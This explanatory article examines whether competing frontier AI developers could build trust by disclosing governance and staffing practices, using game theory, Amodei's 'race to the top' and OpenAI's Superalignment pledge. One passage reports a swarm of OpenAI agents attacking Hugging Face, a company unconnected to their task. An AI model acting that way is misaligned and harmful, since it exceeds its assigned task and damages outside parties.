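# Sharing Governance and Staffing Practices Between Competing AI Developers as a Way to Build Trust

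## Competition between AI developers and what they could tell each other

Sharing governance and staffing practices is a proposed way for competing AI developers to build trust in one another. Frontier developers are the handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Each may spend less on safety than it would like because it expects the others to do the same. Under the proposal, they would tell one another who is responsible for safety, how they decide whether to release a model, and how many people and how much computing power they assign to safety work. A developer that learned its rivals were being careful might then take the risk of being careful too.

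Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, three researchers then at OpenAI, were early to argue that companies need ways to show one another that they follow responsible norms. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), they suggested publicizing decision-making processes and explaining release decisions. In September 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

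### Why a developer that values safety may spend less on it

For Askell and colleagues, responsible AI development means testing a system's safety and security while building it, studying its likely social effects before release, and being ready to delay or abandon it if the results are bad. This takes money and time, and it uses staff and computers that could have been working on the next model. Some of the disadvantages are permanent. A self-driving car with a low speed limit is safer but a worse product, and a company that refuses to build a facial recognition system for fear of misuse gives up the revenue.

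How much a delay hurts a company depends on what it gains by being first. The first company to market can win customers who later find it troublesome to switch, and it can secure scarce chips, data and researchers before its rivals. These first-mover advantages make the distance to the nearest rival important. A developer that wants to spend three months on extra tests can do so and still release first if its closest rival is a year behind. If the rival is only two months behind, the developer would lose the lead by running the same tests, even though its values are the same.

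In most industries, companies have reasons to keep their products safe despite competition. Customers avoid dangerous products, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues expect these incentives to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and often neither the regulator nor the company can. The worst accidents might cost more than a company or its insurer could pay, and liability beyond that amount is no further deterrent. Much of the harm may also fall on people who never bought the product, just as bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the driver. Economists call this a negative externality.

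AI has already harmed an outsider. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company unconnected to their task. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argues that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could have caused a catastrophe.

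### The collective action problem

If one developer shortens its tests to gain time, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's worsens, so the others have a reason to shorten their tests too. Once they all have, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but every system is riskier. This is a race to the bottom on safety. In the extreme case that Askell and colleagues describe, the companies cut safety work so much that winning is worth almost nothing.

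A race of this kind is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Cooperating here means keeping investment in safety at an acceptable level. The companies can still compete over everything else.

An older version of the definition, from the social theorist Jon Elster, requires that each party do better by not cooperating *regardless* of what the others do. Askell and colleagues require only that each do better by not cooperating *given what it expects* the others to do. Under Elster's version, news about a rival could never change a developer's best choice, at least if the companies faced the choice only once. Under the weaker version it can, because the best choice depends on what the developer expects its rivals to do, and information can change that expectation. The case for disclosure therefore assumes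 either that AI developers are in the weaker kind of situation or that they will face the choice often enough to reward and punish one another.

Some collective action problems should not be solved. In a price war, the companies would all be better off if they stopped cutting prices, but their customers would be worse off, and antitrust law exists in part to keep companies from agreeing to stop. A race to the bottom on safety is different because it harms the public as well as the companies.

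Askell and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a race, since their analysis covers pessimistic scenarios with at least a moderate first-mover advantage. Late entrants also have advantages, because they can copy the leader's research and know more about the market and the rules. Some business scholars hold that these benefits often outweigh those of going first. The competition may also be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no end point, in which a developer with a large and growing lead feels little pressure to trade safety for speed. Drug companies also gain from speed, yet they do not generally race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make these companies bear the consequences of their failures.

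Most of the evidence on whether today's frontier developers are in such a race is testimony. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls commercial competition driving a race to the bottom "very real". The Associated Press observed in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that leading developers could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, the profit motive and a White House determined to stay ahead of China stand in the way. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had been preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI said it would wait. *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, a commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, gives a precedent from aviation, where pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of its 737 Max and people died as a result.

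None of this measures how much safety work a developer has dropped because of a rival, and the size of the danger is unknown. The danger is plausible, and people close to it take it seriously, but executives who want rules that would bind their competitors also have an interest in saying that competition forces them to do less safety work.

### What a developer could disclose

Governance disclosure covers who makes safety decisions at a company, what procedure they follow, and who can stop a training run or a release. Staffing disclosure covers the people and resources the company assigns to safety. A rival could infer something from each of the main items.

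| Item | What a rival could infer from it |
|---|---|
| The named person responsible for safety | A senior executive in this job can argue with the chief executive almost as an equal; a junior manager probably cannot. |
| Who can veto a release or stop a training run | If someone outside the product side holds a veto, a bad test result can delay a launch; otherwise the result may be no more than advice. |
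| Board oversight | Directors who see the safety findings before a release are in a position to restrain a chief executive in a hurry. |
| Reporting lines | Safety staff who answer to the head of product put their own careers at risk when they object to that person's launch. |
| Safety headcount, roles and seniority | The number and experience of the staff set a rough ceiling on how much testing the company can do before a deadline. |
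| Share of computing power for safety | Chips that run safety experiments cannot train the next model at the same time, so the share is a rough measure of the speed the company gives up. |
| Channels for employees' concerns | Where employees can report a broken commitment without losing their jobs, the company will find it harder to break one quietly. |
| Departures | A run of resignations from the safety team suggests that the people who know the company's practices best have lost confidence in them, though some may simply have found better pay. |

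The items are more informative together than separately, because a large safety team may be unable to delay anything, and an executive with a veto may have no staff to run tests. Numbers also depend on what a company counts. One developer may include the engineers who stop a chatbot from producing offensive text in its safety headcount while another leaves them out, so a rival would learn very little by comparing the two figures.

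### How this differs from other information that developers share

Most proposals for information sharing between AI developers concern subjects other than governance and staffing practices, and readers can easily confuse support for one kind of sharing with support for another.

Threats and vulnerabilities are the most common subject. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends that sharing schemes spell out what they cover, "such as incidents, near misses, vulnerabilities, and AI-specific failure modes", and keep this apart from product or commercial coordination. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) quotes similar commitments from 2023, in which AI companies said they would work toward sharing information on trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to get around safeguards. NDTV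 Profit reported that US senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for exchanging information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract technology. A company can use such a warning whatever it thinks of the sender. An organization chart has no such direct use and would mainly help a rival predict what the sender will do.

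Developers can also share the results of tests on their models. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists joint testing first among the ways developers can work together, including "cross-red teaming", in which one company attacks another's model to find its weaknesses. Anthropic (2026), in its Advanced AI Framework, wants governments to require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, engage outside evaluators, and disclose results, risks and incidents. A test result describes one model at one time, while governance and staffing information, if it is accurate, bears on how the company will treat future models, which a worried rival needs to know.

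A third subject is capabilities and plans, such as how strong an unreleased model is or when the company means to release it. These facts show where a developer stands in the race but little about how careful it is. In practice, they are hard to keep separate from facts about governance and staffing. A developer that discloses a sudden round of hiring in biological safety may reveal what its next model can do, and one that reports both its total computing power and the share for safety reveals how much remains for training. Some staffing facts, above all pay and hiring plans, are also competitively sensitive information, so rivals that exchange them can breach competition law.

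### Four routes from one developer to another

Two developers can talk directly, which Felstead favours because it allows binding commitments and a hands-on exchange of expertise. But no one else, including other developers, learns what they tell each other.

An industry body can act as an intermediary between competing developers. The main one is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced an information-sharing agreement between its members, but Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works.

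A developer can instead publish the information, knowing that rivals will read it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* does not count this as sharing between companies, because it requires something beyond public disclosure. That requirement seems too strict when the purpose is to build trust. A rival can form a belief from a public document as well as from a private one, and a public claim has the advantage that employees and journalists can contradict it.

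A third party can also look inside the company and report what it finds. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access who would verify that a developer keeps to its safety practices and commitments. Banks already have supervisors of this kind. A rival could then learn that a developer follows its own veto procedure, without the rival seeing the internal documents behind the finding.

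Developers' own policies rarely specify which route they will use to share information, or what they will share through it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) studies the policies in which developers publish which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. It scored one policy 25% for sharing information with peers and governments because the company had not specified what it would share or when.

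### From information to belief, and from belief to conduct

Disclosure eases competitive pressure only if it changes what rivals believe and the changed belief changes what they do. Trust here means the probability that one developer assigns to a rival's developing responsibly. The trust threshold is the lowest level of trust at which developing responsibly is a developer's best choice, given what it stands to gain and lose. If disclosure raises a developer's trust but leaves it below the threshold, the developer's behavior doesn't change.

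A developer may read that a rival has doubled its safety team and dismiss the claim as public relations. Even if it believes the claim, it may still release a model early because a third company has disclosed nothing.

Developers can also change their conduct without trusting each other more. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices drew them, and that "almost without fail" those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, visible practices spread because rivals compete for staff. But this is a chief executive's account of his own strategy, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it.

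There are four main positions on what disclosure would do. The first is that it can raise trust past the threshold at which restraint becomes the sensible choice, even for a company that cares only about profit. The second is that any company can easily describe itself as careful, so rivals should believe only what an outsider has checked or what a careless company could not realistically imitate. The third is that developers who know more about one another may take greater risks, for instance because they discover how close the race is. The fourth, from competition law, is that rivals who exchange information about staff and decisions may end up competing less for workers and customers, or shutting out newcomers, using safety as the excuse.

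## The case that disclosure makes restraint rational

Askell and colleagues argue that a developer can have sound commercial reasons to be careful if it is confident enough that its rivals will be careful too. They use elementary game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

For most of the argument they treat companies as caring only about profit. They find this implausible, since companies are made up of people who care how their products affect others. But motives other than profit usually push towards more caution, so a company that wants only profit is a kind of worst case. They also warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

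### The choice between care and speed

Two developers each decide whether to develop responsibly, which gives four possible outcomes. A different letter stands for the value of each outcome to the first developer.

| | The rival is careful | The rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer is careful** | a | b |
| **The developer cuts corners** | c | d |

The rival has four values of its own, which may be different. Let p be the developer's trust, the probability it assigns to the rival's being careful. If the developer is careful, it gets a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p. If it cuts corners, it gets c or d with the same probabilities. It should therefore be careful when

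p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

The two companies are in a collective action problem when this condition fails for both, even though each would prefer a to d. (A footnote in the paper appears to swap b and c when it lists the changes that favour cooperation, but the inequality is sound.)

Solving for p gives the trust threshold. When a is larger than c and d is larger than b, the developer should be careful if

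p > (d − b) / [(d − b) + (a − c)]

Here d − b is what the developer loses by being careful when its rival is not, and a − c is what it gains by being careful when its rival is careful too. The larger the loss is relative to the gain, the more trust the developer needs.

### An example with two developers

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are about to release models of similar strength. If both finish their safety tests, Alder gets a good share of a market that trusts the product, which is worth 10 to Alder in arbitrary units. If only Alder finishes its tests, Birch takes the customers and Alder gets 0. If only Birch finishes its tests, Alder takes the customers but risks an expensive accident, so the outcome is worth 7 to Alder. If neither finishes its tests, neither gains a lead and both products are risky, which is worth 4 to Alder.

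Alder thinks there is an even chance that Birch will finish its tests. Being careful is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 to Alder, while cutting corners is worth 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.5. Alder therefore cuts corners, although it would most like both companies to be careful. Its trust of 0.5 is below its trust threshold of 4/7, or about 0.57.

Birch now shows Alder that its head of safety can stop a release, does not answer to the head of product, and has enough staff to test a model properly. Alder's trust in Birch rises to 0.67. How far it should rise depends on how easily a careless company could have made the same claims. Alder's values, product and market haven't changed, but being careful is now worth 6.7 and cutting corners about 6.0, so Alder finishes its tests.

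The same information would not have changed Alder's decision if Alder had started at 0.3, because a rise to 0.47 leaves it below the threshold. Nor would it change the decision of a developer that starts at 0.7, which is already being careful. Disclosure therefore has the most effect on undecided rivals.

### The five factors

Askell and colleagues identify trust as one of five factors that make cooperation more likely. The other four are the payoffs. Changing any one payoff by two units would make Alder careful at its original trust of 0.5.

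| Factor | Meaning | Change in Alder's numbers | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Trust | The developer is more confident that its rival will be careful | p rises from 0.5 to 0.67 | stays at 0.57 |
| Shared Upside | Mutual care is worth more | a rises from 10 to 12 | falls to 0.44 |
| Low Exposure | Being the only careful company costs less | b rises from 0 to 2 | falls to 0.40 |
| Low Advantage | Cutting corners against a careful rival is worth less | c falls from 7 to 5 | falls to 0.44 |
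| Shared Downside | Mutual corner-cutting is worth less | d falls from 4 to 2 | falls to 0.40 |

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper for a wider audience, gives examples from other industries. Electronics makers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the European Union. Those that switched had low exposure to competitors that kept using lead, because those competitors could not sell there. A company that departs from the USB connector standard gains little advantage, since its plugs will not fit most devices. The nuclear industry had a shared downside after the accident at Three Mile Island, and it responded by creating and funding its own private inspectorate.

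Ordinary incentives for safety fit the same scheme. Fines and lawsuits reduce c and d, and customers who pay more for a safe product raise a and b.

One change in circumstances can affect several factors at once. A close race makes cutting corners more tempting and also lowers trust, because each developer knows its rival faces the same temptation. Hostility between two companies makes losing to the other more painful, which lowers b. A company that wrongly thinks its system is harmless sees little danger in rushing, which gives more cautious companies reason to expect it to rush.

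A developer can sometimes improve a rival's payoffs by making a promise. In 2018 OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project if one came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did. A careful rival that believed the promise would have had less reason to hurry, since OpenAI would not try to overtake it at the end.

### When no amount of trust is enough

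Suppose that being first is so valuable that cutting corners against a careful rival is worth 12 to Alder instead of 7. If Birch is careful, Alder gets 10 by being careful and 12 by rushing. If Birch rushes, Alder gets 0 by being careful and 4 by rushing. Rushing is better in both cases, so it is better however much Alder trusts Birch. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which fits Elster's stricter definition of a collective action problem. Even if Birch opened all its files to Alder and Alder believed everything in them, Alder's choice would not change.

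Openness can still help if it changes the payoffs. If Alder published its release procedure and regularly admitted visitors, outsiders would learn within weeks about any tests it skipped. Some customers would then hesitate, and Birch could respond before Alder had built up a lead. If early exposure cuts the value of defecting from 12 to 9, Alder again has a trust threshold, at 0.8. That is high, and with trust of 0.67 Alder would still rush.

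Alder's own openness lowers its temptation, while Birch's openness lets Alder notice early that Birch has started to cut corners and end a delay that only helps Birch. If this raises Alder's worst outcome from 0 to 3, the trust Alder needs in order to be careful falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so it is careful at a trust of 0.67. Disclosure can therefore work by changing a developer's beliefs about its rival or the developer's own payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, only a change in payoffs can start the process, and it works best when both companies are open.

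Askell and colleagues think transparency would make developers worry less about irresponsible rivals, reduce the temptation to defect, and make statements about conduct more believable. They also suggest how much a company should be willing to give up for it. In their example, each developer gains 6 units if both move from cutting corners to being careful. An arrangement benefits a developer if it raises the chance of that gain enough to outweigh what the developer gives up, so it may be reasonable to accept some loss of secrecy.

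This case depends on whether real developers face payoffs like those of the Alder that gets 7 by defecting or the Alder that gets 12. Nobody has measured these payoffs, and Askell and colleagues consider it an open question whether an AI race will produce a collective action problem and how bad it would be.

### How trust grows and collapses

A developer that trusts a competitor more is more likely to be careful. If the competitor can see that trust, it has a reason to trust the developer more in return. Distrust builds in the same way. Askell and colleagues call these virtuous and vicious cycles.

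The version in which Alder gets 7 by defecting shows both, if Birch's directors dislike unsafe releases so much that Birch would get only 5 by defecting. Birch's trust threshold is then 4/9, or about 0.44, and its trust in Alder is 0.5, so it is already being careful. Alder does not know this, and it cuts corners because its own trust, at 0.5, is below its threshold of 0.57. Birch notices, its trust in Alder drops to 0.4, and it begins to cut corners as well. Alder now feels that its doubts were justified, although its own conduct caused Birch to cut corners.

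If Birch had described its safety arrangements at the start, and Alder's trust had risen to 0.67, Alder would have finished its tests. Birch would have seen this and trusted Alder more, perhaps enough to overlook a later mistake. The companies and their values are the same in both scenarios. The better outcome requires Birch to have been careful, since an honest account from a careless company would have lowered Alder's trust.

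Mistakes are dangerous in a cycle like this because a company may read an accident or misunderstanding as a betrayal. Askell and colleagues therefore see strategic value in some forgiveness, which can stop a single error from starting a collapse and help two companies recover from one that has already begun.

A real race would also consist of many decisions over several years. When companies expect to meet again, being careful today is worth more because a rival may return the favour, and cheating is worth less because the rival is likely to retaliate. Repetition can thus make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either could catch a hare alone. Each hunter will go after the stag if they expect the other to do so, and Alder makes its choice in the same way in the first example.

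When decisions repeat, Askell and colleagues replace the probability that the rival will be careful with two others, the chance that the rival is careful if the developer is, and the chance that the rival cuts corners if the developer does. Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, Birch sees Alder's choice before making its own and copies it four times out of five. Alder then expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 from being careful and 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.6 from rushing. Being careful is better whenever Birch copies Alder more than two-thirds of the time.

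If Birch cannot tell whether Alder tested its model, Alder's choice has no influence on Birch's, and the dilemma returns. A company that discloses its governance and staffing lets its rival see good conduct and reciprocate.

Askell and colleagues think their reasoning errs towards pessimism because most of it considers only a single decision. They make an exception for very fast progress, which would leave less time for retaliation or reward and make development more like a single game. Seven years later, this exception looks important. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that "everything is happening faster", with AI overtaking human abilities in one field after another.

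### Common knowledge and openness

Even if Alder knows that Birch is careful, Birch may not know that Alder knows. Birch may then expect that fear will make Alder rush, and may rush first. The companies need common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Askell and colleagues think that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation, particularly between countries with different languages and cultures. They cite the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose many signatories committed to avoiding an arms race, but they concede that such commitments are still abstract.

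Publishing has an advantage over talking in private because every developer can read a public document and assume that the others have read it too.

Askell and colleagues suggest that besides publishing its decision procedures and explaining its releases, a developer can describe in accessible terms how its systems work and let outsiders visit its laboratory. It can also open individual systems to close inspection, such as by paying people who find faults. Explaining a release decision shows rivals which considerations can slow the developer down. When they wrote, for example, OpenAI was releasing its language model GPT-2 in stages because of safety and security concerns. Visitors can check whether the committee described in the published procedure actually meets.

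The paper's list covers governance better than staffing, since it includes decision procedures but not headcount or computing power. The support for staffing disclosure is in OpenAI's summary, which recommends more transparency about the resources companies invest in safety as a way to build trust, alongside public commitments to a high standard and joint work on safety benchmarks.

Neither text asks for complete openness. Askell and colleagues say that full transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability in every case, and that companies should withhold private data and systems that are easy to misuse. But too little openness can prevent an agreement. In debates over autonomous weapons, some parties have refused strict rules, arguing that nobody could monitor whether others complied.

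Companies can also increase openness in small steps. Alder might name the executive responsible for safety and wait for Birch to do the same, then publish its release procedure, and later admit visitors. At each stage, Alder risks only a little and learns whether Birch reciprocates before risking more. Askell and colleagues think that openness is especially powerful when companies build it up gradually. Sharma (2026) reported in *From AI race to AI brakes* that in September 2026, after Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt the practice too.

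One developer still has to disclose first. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, modeled this problem among states that mistrust one another. In the model, trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A first step that carries some risk is then evidence of trustworthiness, because an untrustworthy state would be less inclined to take it.

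### What the two-company model leaves out

Askell and colleagues describe three ways in which their model is too simple, and each one makes disclosure harder to use. First, cooperation comes in degrees. Alder can choose to test for anywhere from two weeks to ten, and a document showing that Birch has a safety team barely narrows down how long Birch will test.

Companies can also defect without meaning to. A developer may invest very little in safety because it did not foresee the consequences. It could describe its practices honestly and its rivals could believe it, yet everyone could still overestimate how safe the resulting model would be.

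Finally, companies may not be able to tell whether a rival has kept an agreement. If two developers promise "adequate" testing and one releases a model after three weeks, the promise may be too vague to judge whether it was broken. Governance disclosure could help if a company stated in advance which test results would stop a release and who would decide, rather than saying only that safety comes first.

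Having more rivals also makes restraint harder to justify. Suppose that Alder has four rivals, that any one of them could take its customers by being careless, and that Alder gives each an independent 0.85 chance of being careful. The chance that all four are careful is only about 0.52, which is below Alder's original threshold of 0.57. Amodei made a similar point in a 2024 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, when he said that it does not matter if three of five companies are safe and the other two are not. He was arguing for regulation because he did not think companies could be trusted to keep to voluntary plans.

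More trust does not always help. In some games, a developer gains most from being careful when its rival is careless, so trusting the rival more makes the developer less careful. Askell and colleagues set these cases aside.

### The race to the top

Amodei has a different account of how one company's practices can improve another's, which he calls the race to the top. A company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market forces then push its rivals to adopt it. His September 2026 essay describes the aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". The phrase "race to the top" does not refer to building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

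Amodei's main example is recruitment, where rivals take an interest in a practice after hearing from recruits that it drew them to Anthropic. The recruits carry information about one developer's practices to another without any agreement between the two developers. He writes that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

In the interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei said that interpretability research, the study of what happens inside an AI model, spread this way. Anthropic set up an early interpretability team when the work had no commercial use. Job candidates found it attractive, Amodei told them to say so elsewhere, and other companies soon had interpretability teams too. He thought some were inspired by the research and others did not want to look less responsible than Anthropic.

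This mechanism needs very little trust. Amodei said in the same interview that it sets aside the question of "who trusts who". It works by changing the payoffs, as the prisoner's dilemma with Alder and Birch shows. Suppose that when only one company is careful, it gains recruits worth 3 units and its careless rival loses the same amount. The value of being the only careful company rises from 0 to 3, the value of being the only careless one falls from 12 to 9, and the trust threshold is 0.5. If the recruits are worth 5 units, the two values become 5 and 7. Alder then does best by being careful whatever Birch does, even if it doesn't trust Birch at all.

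Once both companies have the practice, neither gains recruits from it. Amodei accepts that copying removes Anthropic's advantage and says Anthropic must then find something new to offer. But a company that dropped the practice would start losing recruits again, so the practice could last.

In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei similarly said that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months of Anthropic publishing its safety framework, and that Anthropic sometimes copies them. He had been less sweeping in the earlier interview, where he said that some companies had no such mechanism.

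Even if events happened in the order Amodei describes, other companies may have set up interpretability teams because the research had become promising. The example also may not apply well to governance. An interpretability team gives researchers interesting work and slows a company down relatively little, whereas a safety executive who can stop a launch may delay the company by months. Rivals would copy that veto only if recruits cared a great deal about it.

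Job candidates may also say they care about a practice when they do not. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, pointed out in December 2026 that candidates for a job at Anthropic have to show they fit its culture. They may therefore praise a practice to get the job and repeat the praise to the companies they reject, which would then overestimate its importance to recruiting. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good, but he is uneasy about the method. A rival that copied the practice to win recruits would have no commercial reason to keep it if it later found that recruits did not much care.

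Mowshowitz's second objection is that spreading Anthropic's standards is not worth speeding up the whole industry, because he considers even those standards badly inadequate. Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the field. Both agree that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei says only that the example is less powerful from there, and he does not estimate how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling behind.

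## The case that only checked or costly disclosure builds trust

In the example of Alder and Birch, Birch describes its safety arrangements and Alder's trust rises from 0.5 to 0.67, which is enough to make Alder careful. But a careless Birch would have good reason to say the same thing. If its payoffs are the same as Alder's, it gets 7 when Alder is careful and only 4 when Alder rushes too. Alder knows this, so it should discount what Birch says.

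### Cheap talk and costly signals

A statement is cheap talk if it is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. For example, a careless developer can write that safety is its first priority as easily as a careful one can. A costly signal is an act that a company without the claimed intention would find too burdensome to imitate.

The signal works because a careless company would lose more by sending it than a careful one would. Suppose Birch lets an outside body hold back any release until Birch has finished its tests. If Birch meant to finish them anyway, it loses perhaps 1 unit in paperwork and arguments. A company that meant to skip them would lose its early launch, worth perhaps 5. If being believed is worth 3 to either company, only the careful one will accept the arrangement. Alder would learn nothing from an advertising campaign about safety, however expensive, because it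 would cost both companies the same. A developer that delays a training run may also be sending a credible signal, if a careless rival would lose too much by doing the same.

Outside checks can also help distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Fewer careless companies will make a false statement if an inspector is likely to expose it, and some that do will fail the inspection.

### How far a statement should move a rival

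Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much a statement is worth. Let t be Alder's trust before the statement, g the share of committed developers that would make it, and u the share of uncommitted developers that would make it. After hearing the statement, Alder's trust should be

t·g / (t·g + (1 − t)·u)

Suppose Alder starts at 0.5. The rates below are invented, since nobody has measured them.

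| | Committed developers | Uncommitted developers | Trust if Birch makes the claim (or passes the check) | Trust if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked claim | 90% | 80% | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Checked claim | 90% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.13 |

Alder's trust threshold is 0.57, so the unchecked claim leaves its behavior unchanged and the checked claim makes it careful. The result depends on the ratio between the rates at which committed and uncommitted developers make the claim. Starting from 0.5, Alder becomes careful only if committed developers are at least a third more likely to make it. If 90% of committed developers make the claim, at most 67.5% of uncommitted ones can.

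An unchecked claim still has some value in this calculation. A developer that says nothing when nearly everyone else makes the claim loses a good deal of trust. Making the claim would also raise a rival's trust from 0.55 to 0.58, which would be enough if the rival was already close to its threshold.

Birch gains very little by adding more weak claims, because a company willing to exaggerate the size of its safety team will probably exaggerate its head of safety's authority as well. Three claims of this kind would raise Alder's estimate from 0.5 to 0.59 if each were independent evidence, so the actual increase is probably smaller.

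### Why governance and staffing claims are hard to check

Anyone can confirm who heads safety at a company, but the number of people working on safety is much harder to check because "safety staff" has no agreed definition. If 200 engineers each spend one day a week on safety, a company can report 200 safety staff or 40 without lying. It can also double its reported safety headcount by relabeling an existing team.

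Formal authority is easy to describe, but the description doesn't show who prevails in a disagreement. If an executive has never used a veto over releases, the reason may be that no release was dangerous, or that using the veto would have ended the executive's career. An outsider would have to see a real disagreement to tell which explanation is right.

Staffing can also change after the company describes it. By the time it trains its next model, the team may have shrunk or gone.

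### The Superalignment pledge

The best-documented example of these problems is OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the team on July 5, 2023. The team aimed to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the effort over four years. Leike called this "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

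A rival had reason to take this pledge more seriously than a slogan, because OpenAI had specified an amount and a timeframe, put two senior people in charge, and promised a resource it could otherwise have used to train its next model.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then told the team's remaining 25 or so members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

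Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI gave it far less in its quarterly computing budgets, and senior managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish research in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas. According to OODA Loop, a member of the team also said that OpenAI often denied requests for a fraction of the promised computing power.

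Five of Kahn's sources said the trouble got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman soon returned, but another said the team had been short of computing power from the start. The sources agreed that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue successfully for the team's share. He never went back to work after Altman's return but did not formally leave until May. An organization chart from early 2024 could therefore have listed him, a co-founder, as leader of a team he no longer directed.

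An outsider could not have tested the pledge even with access to OpenAI's accounts, because OpenAI had not told the team how to calculate the 20%. One source said it might have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The pledge also counted only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power later grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be 2% of the new total.

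These gaps also make it hard to prove that OpenAI broke its promise. It disbanded the team less than one year into the four-year period. It had pledged the computing power to the problem and expected "many teams" to contribute, whereas Kahn's sources described what one team received. Still, OpenAI called this team its main research bet, and the announcement is hard to reconcile with repeatedly refusing the team more computing power when it had received so much less than the pledged amount.

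OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and said the company had to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes. They put more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI also said it had moved the researchers into its broader research arm. Safety researchers may have more influence when they work beside the people building the models, but this makes them harder for outsiders to count.

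Departures continued. By August 2024, Fortune (2024) could name eight more researchers who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman.

The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that Altman later reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources for "safety measures". This is a different promise, because a company could meet it with routine tests of current products and do no research on superintelligence.

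A private contract can also weaken a public promise, as may have happened with OpenAI's 2018 commitment to assist a safety-conscious rival. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* relays an account in which Amodei, then at OpenAI, made preserving this commitment his top safety demand during a deal with Microsoft. Altman agreed, but Amodei later found that the contract let Microsoft block any merger. Altman says he does not remember the confrontation that followed. If the account is right, a rival relying on the published promise could not have known about the clause.

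### Ways to make a claim checkable

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) propose ways for AI developers to make verifiable claims, which they define as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. They point out that air passengers trust a manufacturer because of the laws, technologies and institutions behind airline safety, not because of the manufacturer's publicity about safety. One purpose of the proposals is to let a developer verify that its competitors will follow best practices rather than cut corners.

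Third-party auditing applies most directly to governance and staffing. An auditor could compare a published release procedure with the records of actual releases and could count safety staff at every company by the same rule. Such audits were still some way off in 2020, when Brundage and colleagues recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and pay for them.

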